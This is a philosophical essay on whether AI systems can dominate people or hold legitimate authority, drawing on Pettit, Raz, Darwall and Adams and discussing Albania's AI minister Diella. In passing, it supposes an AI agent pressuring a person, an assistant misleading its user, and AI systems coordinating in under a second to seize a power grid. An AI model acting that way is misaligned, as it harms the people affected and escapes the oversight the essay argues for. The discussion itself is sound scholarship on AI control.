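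Pettit's theory has less to offer when a machine is not an agent even by his standard. He says that people can suffer an injustice that nobody committed, as when a new technology makes their skills worthless, and that they can complain to a government that can put it right. A resident moved by such a machine could complain to the council if the council could find him another home. If nobody could help, as with the dead legislator's automata, he would have no one to complain to. Republicans who believe that structures can dominate would still say that he was dominated. Bales's other two categories also apply, since people can lose the ability to live well, or their say in how society develops, without any agent having power over them.

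Pettit adds another condition that fits machines badly. He says a dominator must know that it has the means to interfere, because someone who doesn't know this is not really able to. That is plausible for a man who has forgotten the key in his pocket, but an AI agent might pressure a real person very effectively while wrongly believing that it was in a simulation. The agent's ignorance of its power would not improve that person's position.

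### Who can stop the system

A republican cares most about whether the people subject to a system can control it, because goodwill does not prevent domination. The simplest kind of control is being able to stop the system.

Suppose a woman who gambles too much tells an AI assistant to block betting sites and to lift the block only 24 hours after she asks. The assistant restricts her choices, as the friend with the key does, but it does not dominate her, because she controls the restriction. It would dominate her if it misled her about what it was blocking, because she can't control interference she doesn't know about. The loan officer's freedom to ignore a score doesn't give the applicant this kind of control.

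Many systems can be stopped only by the firm that runs them. Hamilton argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate their users in this way. In one of his examples, a man secretly shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements won't give away the surprise. He has changed his behaviour because of what the algorithm might do, even though nobody has interfered with him. Users lack what Pettit calls "antipower", the ability to exercise power in return over those who govern their lives. Muldoon and Raekstad make a similar argument about gig companies, and Maas makes one about the developers of AI systems.

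If the firm's system is itself an agent, it may dominate its users too. Lazar tests for machine power by asking whether any other agent effectively controls the system, while Pettit asks whether the people subject to it do. A firm that can switch its system off at any moment satisfies Lazar's concern, but this protects users only if they, or a government they control, can make the firm do it. Similarly, a slave whose overseer takes orders from the owner still has to fear both of them. Hamilton thinks governments will struggle to exercise such control because technology firms operate in many countries and develop products faster than regulators can respond.

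A system that is an agent and that nobody can stop dominates people, however kindly it treats them. Citizens who want to remain free therefore have to insist beforehand that some people be able to stop the system and that the public control those people.

### Simpson's objection

Simpson argues that nobody could ever be free in the republican sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, but none of whom is strong enough to do it alone. If one master is eager to interfere and the other two are benevolent, the slave is clearly dominated, since either of the benevolent masters could change his mind and join the first. Simpson thinks the slave is dominated even if all three are benevolent, because he still depends on their goodwill and would be wise to keep them happy.

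But everyone lives among people who could join forces against them. Citizens can't rely on the state to solve this problem. Pettit says they must be able to resist the state together, by revolution if necessary. If they can do that, they can also join forces against any one citizen. If they can't, the state dominates them all. Either way, no one is free. Simpson's solution is to accept the traditional republican view that freedom depends on civic virtue, so it matters whether the people around us are decent.

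If he is right, Sparrow's argument faces serious problems. People would already be unfree in Pettit's sense, so a friendly superintelligence could not take that freedom away. And if our neighbours' decency can help to make us free, it is hard to see why a machine's friendliness could not. Making AI friendly would then be part of protecting freedom, whereas Sparrow calls it a distraction. Sparrow could still reply that when some citizens join forces against a neighbour, others can join forces to defend him, but by assumption no group of humans could defend anyone against the superintelligence.

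Pettit replies that Simpson has confused two kinds of possibility. You are dominated now if an existing agent could interfere with you, but you are only at risk of being dominated if people might one day form a group that could. Suppose you walk into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate you if each of them knows that the others would support him in telling you to leave. If they don't know this, they don't yet have that power.

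Pettit argues that the citizens who check the state can carry out certain ready-made plans as a group, such as voting a government out, but have no such plan for persecuting a neighbour. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules don't give them a way to attack cyclists together.

This answer is reasonable for human crowds, which usually take time to organise, but it is less reassuring for machines. Suppose any two of three friendly AI systems could together take over a country's electricity grid. By Simpson's standard, the three already dominate the country. By Pettit's, they may not until each system knows that another would support it, but they could exchange that information in less than a second, so people living there would be unwise to rely on the distinction.

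### Domination or subordination

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. According to Pettit, Kolodny locates the wrong in subordination, which means ranking below another person as an inferior. Subordination differs from domination in ways that matter for AI. People are subordinated only if they register the other's greater power, for example by fearing it or feeling grateful that it isn't used. They can be subordinated only to individual human beings. Kolodny accepts that "the will of a collective or artificial person" might dominate someone, but he thinks it makes little sense to call anyone inferior to such a being.

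On this view, Minsky's remark about pets is misleading, because a superintelligence could not be our superior in the relevant sense. Kolodny allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, but thinks inferiority to another person is more clearly so. He also says that the state, without its robes and badges, is "other people", and one could say the same of a firm whose executives decide what its AI may do to users. Those users might be subordinated to the executives, even though they could not be subordinated to the AI.

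In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit's main answer is that if subordination were the only problem, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well disposed towards her and perhaps to regret having the power. Nora could also end her subordination by refusing to submit, which would make her partly to blame if she did not. Pettit finds it more natural to object to the power itself, which only a change in the law would reliably remove.

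Kolodny also complains that republicans worry about what might happen in an imaginary world when they should attend to this one. Pettit responds that Torvald's power is a fact about the actual world, whether or not he uses it. The same would be true of a machine's power to take away people's homes, even if the machine never used it.

Pettit's answer is convincing about power. A friendly superintelligence would be like the well-disposed Torvald, except that no legislature could change its position. Kolodny's claim that artificial beings can't be our superiors is less convincing. It is plausible for a state or a company, which nobody meets as an individual, but an AI system that talked with people every day, remembered them and expected their deference would be more like a person in this respect. If people came to flatter it and seek its approval, they might reasonably say they had become its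 inferiors as well as its subjects.

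## Whether an AI system could have legitimate authority

Bales's definition of domination leaves open whether a friendly superintelligence could have a right to rule people. Having that right is different from being able to make people comply. Lit Hub's *Parenting 101* illustrates the difference with a robber who demands your money at gunpoint. He has power over you, since you will pay, but you have no duty to pay him. By contrast, a father who tells his son to wash the dishes gives him a new duty.

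Institutional backing also does not establish that an AI system has legitimate authority. Joseph Raz distinguishes legitimate authority from de facto authority. Himma (2026), in *Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right*, traces de facto authority to social facts, such as rules that authorise someone to direct others. A hospital could already give a program de facto authority by ordering its nurses to follow it. Whether the program would then have a right to direct them depends on what makes authority legitimate.

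### Raz's service conception

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers that an authority must serve the people under it by helping them do what they already have good reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls this the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. It has four main parts, where A is the authority and B is the person under it:

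- The normal justification thesis says that A normally has authority over B if B is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting A's directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly.
- The independence condition says that the matter must be one on which it is better for B to act on the right reasons than to decide for herself.
- The dependence thesis says that A should base its directives on reasons that already apply to B.
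- The pre-emption thesis says that A's directive replaces some of B's own reasons and does not merely add one more to them.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates pre-emption with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Suppose a member thinks her children's fun outweighs the risk. The board was already supposed to consider both, so its rule replaces her own weighing. The rule gives her a reason to leave the toys at home and also a reason not to act on her reasons for bringing them.

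Raz's theory accommodates machines unusually well, because the normal justification thesis does not mention A's mind or origins. The dependence thesis is a more likely obstacle. As Kirby states it, directives must come from the authority's own attempt to weigh B's reasons, and a simple scoring program arguably attempts nothing. A follower of Raz could require only that the program's output reflect those reasons. Even this would exclude a program that a hospital trained to save money when the nurses' task was to protect patients. The legal scholar Hugo Cyr therefore asks, in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, what government systems are trained to optimise.

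### A nurse and a triage program

Suppose a nurse on a night telephone line decides which callers need an ambulance. Hospital records show that she decides rightly on 70 calls in 100 when she works alone, and on 85 in 100 when she follows a triage program. The gain is

P(right | she follows the program) − P(right | she decides alone) = 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15

Unlike Dahl's M, this figure measures how much better the nurse decides. A system could have a very high M and still make her decisions worse.

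The 15 extra right decisions are a good reason for the nurse to follow the program. She has no special claim to make her own mistakes with other people's lives, so the independence condition is easy to meet. But the average may hide calls on which the program does worse than she does. Suppose 20 of the 100 calls are about children:

| | Right when deciding alone | Right when following the program |
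|---|---|---|
| 80 calls about adults | 54 | 73 |
| 20 calls about children | 16 | 12 |
| All 100 calls | 70 | 85 |

The program meets the normal justification thesis for adults only. If the nurse follows it for adults and trusts herself about children, she is right on 89 calls, 73 about adults and 16 about children. Raz's theory limits governments in the same way. Himma's *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (2007) says Raz thinks that even reasonably just states claim more authority than they have under the thesis.

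The figures also concern only the nurse. They do not show that the program has authority over a caller, who has different reasons and might decide well or badly without it. For example, an old man who understands the risk may prefer to stay at home with his wife.

Some choices fail the independence condition however good the advice is. Suppose 70 out of 100 marriages are still happy after ten years when people choose their own spouses, and 85 out of 100 when they obey a matching program. Kirby explains that Raz values autonomy because people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing projects, commitments and relationships. Choosing a spouse is part of what makes the marriage one's own. The program might still give useful advice, but the 15 extra happy marriages would not give it a right to decide.

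### Being right without having a right

Himma objects that someone can usually benefit from expert advice without treating it as an order. A patient can give her doctor's opinion great weight and still make up her own mind. The normal justification thesis compares following an authority with acting on one's own judgement, so it leaves out this middle course.

In the triage example, the program makes seven mistakes on the 80 calls about adults. Suppose the nurse sees its answer and overrides it only when she is very confident. If she corrects four of its mistakes and wrongly overrides two of its right answers, she is right on 73 + 4 − 2 = 75 calls, which is better than the 73 she would get right by always obeying. If she is tired, corrects two mistakes and wrongly overrides six right answers, she is right on only 69. Whether she should obey depends on how good she is at spotting the program's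 mistakes.

Himma accepts that obeying an adviser may make sense if the adviser is infallible about our interests or if we can't judge the advice competently. This exception matters more for machines than for most human experts. If AI systems come to know far more than their users, second-guessing the systems will more often do harm.

But Himma has another argument, which applies even to a perfect adviser. If someone always correctly tells you what morality requires and has no other claim to authority, you ought to do what she tells you, but only because it is right. Her saying so adds nothing to your obligation. The same would be true of a perfect machine.

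Stephen Darwall makes a similar point with the example of a financial expert. Darwall might save more for retirement if he did whatever she told him, yet she has no right to give him orders. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, examines Raz's reply. Raz agrees that she lacks practical authority, the kind that gives people reasons to act simply by directing them. She has epistemic authority, meaning her opinion gives Darwall a reason to believe something. Once she has named the best fund, he knows as well as she does which one to choose, so he no longer needs to treat her words as an order. McBride points out that this assumes he can know that she knows better.

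This reply is a problem for anyone who wants to base machine authority on accuracy. When the triage program reports that a caller needs an ambulance, the nurse can simply believe it. On Raz's own reasoning, the program looks like an expert adviser, and the figures of 70 and 85 don't give it a right to command her.

Raz thinks coordination is different from expertise. Suppose ten nurses share four ambulances and several calls are equally urgent. No nurse can work out alone where the next ambulance should go, because that depends on what the other nine do. If a program assigns the ambulances, its decision gives each nurse a new reason to act. Himma would say that she should comply because ignoring the plan could leave a caller without help, not because the program issued it. He says the same about a driver on the wrong side of the road, who does wrong by endangering people. His point is sound,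 but the program still has a useful role that an adviser does not. A machine's claim to practical authority is stronger when it coordinates people than when it only knows more than they do.

### Accountability and standing

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) argues that Raz offers reasons of the wrong kind. The benefit of obeying someone may be a reason to do as she says, but it does not show that she is entitled to demand it. A review of Darwall's book *The Second Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates his view with a private whose sergeant orders him to do push-ups. If the order is valid and the private refuses, he is accountable to the sergeant and in some sense wrongs him, as well as making a mistake.

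Darwall thinks reasons of this kind presuppose relations of authority and accountability between persons, a condition that is much harder for a machine to meet. A nurse who ignores the triage program without good reason may wrong the caller or the hospital, but it is hard to see how she could wrong the program. The program also couldn't answer to her for a bad instruction, as a sergeant should answer to a private. Himma (2024) similarly argues in *The Nature of Authority* that authoritative directives come from personal, rationally competent beings. On that account, a machine that is not a personal being can't issue one.

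Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, accepts much of Raz's theory but thinks it makes authority too easy to acquire. Critics have worried that it would put people under the authority of personal trainers, cooking instructors and reliable computers. Adams argues that whoever gives a command needs the standing to demand obedience, and sets four conditions:

- The person under authority already has a duty important enough to override her right to decide for herself.
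- She is more likely to fulfil that duty by following the commands than by using her own judgement.
- The one who commands understands and accepts the responsibility of commanding.
- The one who commands is trustworthy enough, given how vulnerable obedience makes the other person.

Adams imagines two friends, one of them a doctor, who find badly injured hikers far from help. The doctor may give her friend orders because he has a duty to help, she knows what to do, she accepts responsibility, and he can trust her. If she mainly wanted to study hiking injuries, her expertise would not be enough, because she would be committed to the wrong reasons. Her friend should then check her instructions for himself.

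The triage program can meet the first two conditions, since the nurse has a duty to callers and fulfils it better with the program's help. The other two are harder to meet. A program can't accept responsibility for people if it doesn't understand that they depend on it. Adams also thinks trustworthiness requires commitment to the right reasons as well as competence, and a good record shows only competence. This partly overlaps with the dispute about moral agency, but Adams requires less than full moral agency.

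A follower of Raz can reply that the program doesn't need authority of its own. On Adams's account of institutions, a clerk can have a government office's authority without being personally trustworthy, because the institution delegates that authority to her. The institution as a whole must be competent, accept responsibility and have rules that prevent abuse. Adams even allows that an official could exercise authority without intending to, for example by stamping an order by accident. If so, a program's lack of intentions doesn't necessarily make its instructions invalid.

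A hospital program that assigns ambulances seems the best case for a machine with legitimate authority. The hospital authorises the program, monitors its decisions and answers for them. Nurses then have a duty to follow its assignments, and Darwall can say that they owe this duty to the hospital and the callers. But the program's authority is derived from the hospital's, much like a traffic light's is derived from those who authorise it. It also depends on the hospital being able to correct the program. If nobody can do that, the hospital no longer meets its responsibilities, and the program loses its legitimate authority.

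### Whether people can know that an authority is legitimate

Raz adds that authority must be knowable. Someone who follows a directive but cannot find out whether its source meets the conditions is right only by luck. Placani doubts that people can meet this requirement and gives three reasons.

Placani's main objection is that the normal justification thesis shows only that people would do well to act *as if* A were legitimate. They can accept this as a working assumption without believing that A is legitimate. Raz could answer that, when the other conditions also hold, being useful to B in this way is what makes A legitimate, so there is no further fact for B to discover. Placani's other two objections are harder to dismiss. People may have no common scale for comparing the value of a better decision with the value of deciding for themselves. They may also be unable to tell whether a directive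 improved matters, because what the right reasons require is often vague.

None of this is unique to machines, and a stable program can be easier to test than a person. The hospital can run it on 10,000 old calls, far more than it could reasonably ask a nurse to assess, and compare its answers with what happened to the patients. But if the supplier changes the model every month, last year's results may be a poor guide to how it performs tonight. Some errors also go undetected. If the program tells a caller to stay in bed and she recovers without help, nobody may learn that she needed an ambulance. The nurse can't check any of this herself, so she has to rely on whoever did the testing.

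Kirby finds a further difficulty in Raz's theory, one that would matter wherever people disagree about AI. Suppose the program is reliable but half the nurses do not believe it is. If authority depends on that belief, the program has none over these nurses, however many callers would benefit. If it doesn't, they may have a duty to obey a program they sincerely judge unreliable, which makes it harder for Raz to maintain that people under authority still rely on their own judgement. Kirby thinks different parts of Raz's work support different answers, and that Raz has to choose between them.

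### What power is for, how it works and who has it

Lazar starts from objections to power that apply even when someone uses it well. Power can restrict individual freedom, create unequal relations, and stop people from deciding together how to live. Good results may outweigh these objections, but Lazar argues that such results fully answer the objections only when power also meets standards for how it works and who holds it.

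Lazar's first standard, substantive justification, is that power must serve justified ends. The triage program might meet it by saving lives and treating callers fairly. He illustrates the second, procedural legitimacy, with the rule of law, under which decision-makers treat like cases alike, people can understand and contest decisions, and those who persistently misuse power risk dismissal. The third, proper authority, requires that the people exercising power have the right to do so within the institution. The more an institution affects people's lives, the more important it is that its authority come from those people.

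Raz's normal justification thesis mainly concerns the first standard. Someone who follows it strictly might argue that explanations are irrelevant, since people are not supposed to recheck the reasons behind an authority's directives. Cyr considers this argument and answers that procedural fairness may still require transparency. A man whose mother died waiting for an ambulance needs to know why the program ranked her below someone else, even if the nurse was right to follow it. Lazar suspects that some complex models could never meet this standard.

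Lazar illustrates the third standard with the COVID-19 contact-tracing apps that depended on Google and Apple. The two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made that choice.

The same complaint applies to proposals to make AI safe by giving it good values. Lazar thinks many people who work on alignment write as if good goals were enough. Even if a city's housing system had good goals, people could still ask who gave it the right to move them. If an elected council gave it that right and can take it away, the system is again acting on delegated authority.

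### Decisions that the public cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher developed the worry about procedure in a 2016 paper, *The Threat of Algocracy*. Algocracy is government through algorithms that structure and limit what people can do. Danaher argues that it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, because legitimacy depends partly on whether people can take part in those decisions and understand them.

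Danaher builds on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund accepts that some people may know more than others about what a government should do, but he denies that this entitles them to rule, because others could reasonably reject any particular claim about who the experts are. Danaher sees a similar problem when a government relies on systems whose reasoning the public can't follow, because the government is then asking citizens to accept decisions for reasons that nobody can explain to them.

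Danaher considers several responses, including human review of algorithmic decisions and technology that would help people keep up with the machines, but doubts they would be enough. A reviewer who can't follow the reasoning may approve whatever the system recommends.

Danaher's argument is strongest against models that even specialists can't explain. Few citizens follow a central bank's reasoning, but journalists and members of parliament can question its governor, and other economists can argue with her in public. This kind of scrutiny is unavailable if nobody can say why a model reached its decision. The argument gives much less reason to object to a benefits calculator with published rules.

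### Decisions that should stay with people

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should never hand certain decisions, such as judging a defendant, to computers, whatever computers became able to do. He had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed that people confided in it and credited it with understanding. He accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible, but he distinguished judgement from calculation and thought that computers lacked the wisdom and compassion these decisions require.

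Weizenbaum's claim that computers must not judge defendants can be read in two ways. One is that computers would judge badly. In that case better computers could answer the objection, and a follower of Raz would want to measure how badly human judges do. The other is that defendants deserve to be judged by someone who could understand what prison is like, in which case no degree of accuracy would answer the objection. This second, more interesting reading resembles Raz's independence condition, but Raz asks whether people should decide for themselves, while Weizenbaum asks whether a human being should decide about them.

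Cyr distinguishes "functional" from "existential" authorities. On functional matters, such as assigning ambulances, people mostly want the right result. On existential matters, it may be more important that the decision is the community's own, that a responsible moral agent makes it, or that someone takes its meaning seriously. Cyr thinks that whether an issue is functional or existential depends on how people regard it, not on its nature, so one country might let a program set school catchment areas while another insists on a public debate.

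This makes Weizenbaum's limit less absolute, but it gives citizens a better question to debate than whether a machine is clever enough. Cyr also warns that automation can weaken people's skills and attention. If a court lets software decide cases for twenty years, it may no longer have judges who can decide them.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI system, as minister for public procurement. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Rama said the ministries would gradually hand decisions about public tenders over to Diella, and that this would make tenders completely free of corruption.

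The BBC described Diella's ministerial appointment as symbolic, since Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens at least 18 years old. The decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The opposition Democratic Party called the arrangement unconstitutional and said it would take the matter to the Constitutional Court.

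On paper, a person answers for Diella, and any authority it has over tenders is delegated. Adams's conditions therefore apply to the Albanian government as a whole. Reuters reported at the time of the announcement that the government had given no details of human oversight or of how it would prevent manipulation of the system. In December 2025 prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Suspicion does not establish guilt, and the case did not concern Diella's decisions, but it shows why a program's inability to take bribes is not enough. Officials can still write a tender's requirements to suit one firm, or change the program.

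Rama's promise also addresses only part of the normal justification thesis. To show that Diella serves Albanians better than officials do, the government would have to compare the price and quality of the contracts each would award, as well as any bribes. Lazar's other standards would require that a losing bidder be able to learn why it lost and challenge the result.

This was the position at the end of 2025, and Diella's powers may have changed since. Rama had announced a gradual handover, but this does not show how many contracts, if any, the system later awarded by itself. Despite its title, Diella is an adviser if it only ranks bids and an official signs. But if its choice binds the state, a construction company that loses a road contract can reasonably demand an explanation from Rama, because the decree made him responsible for the system.
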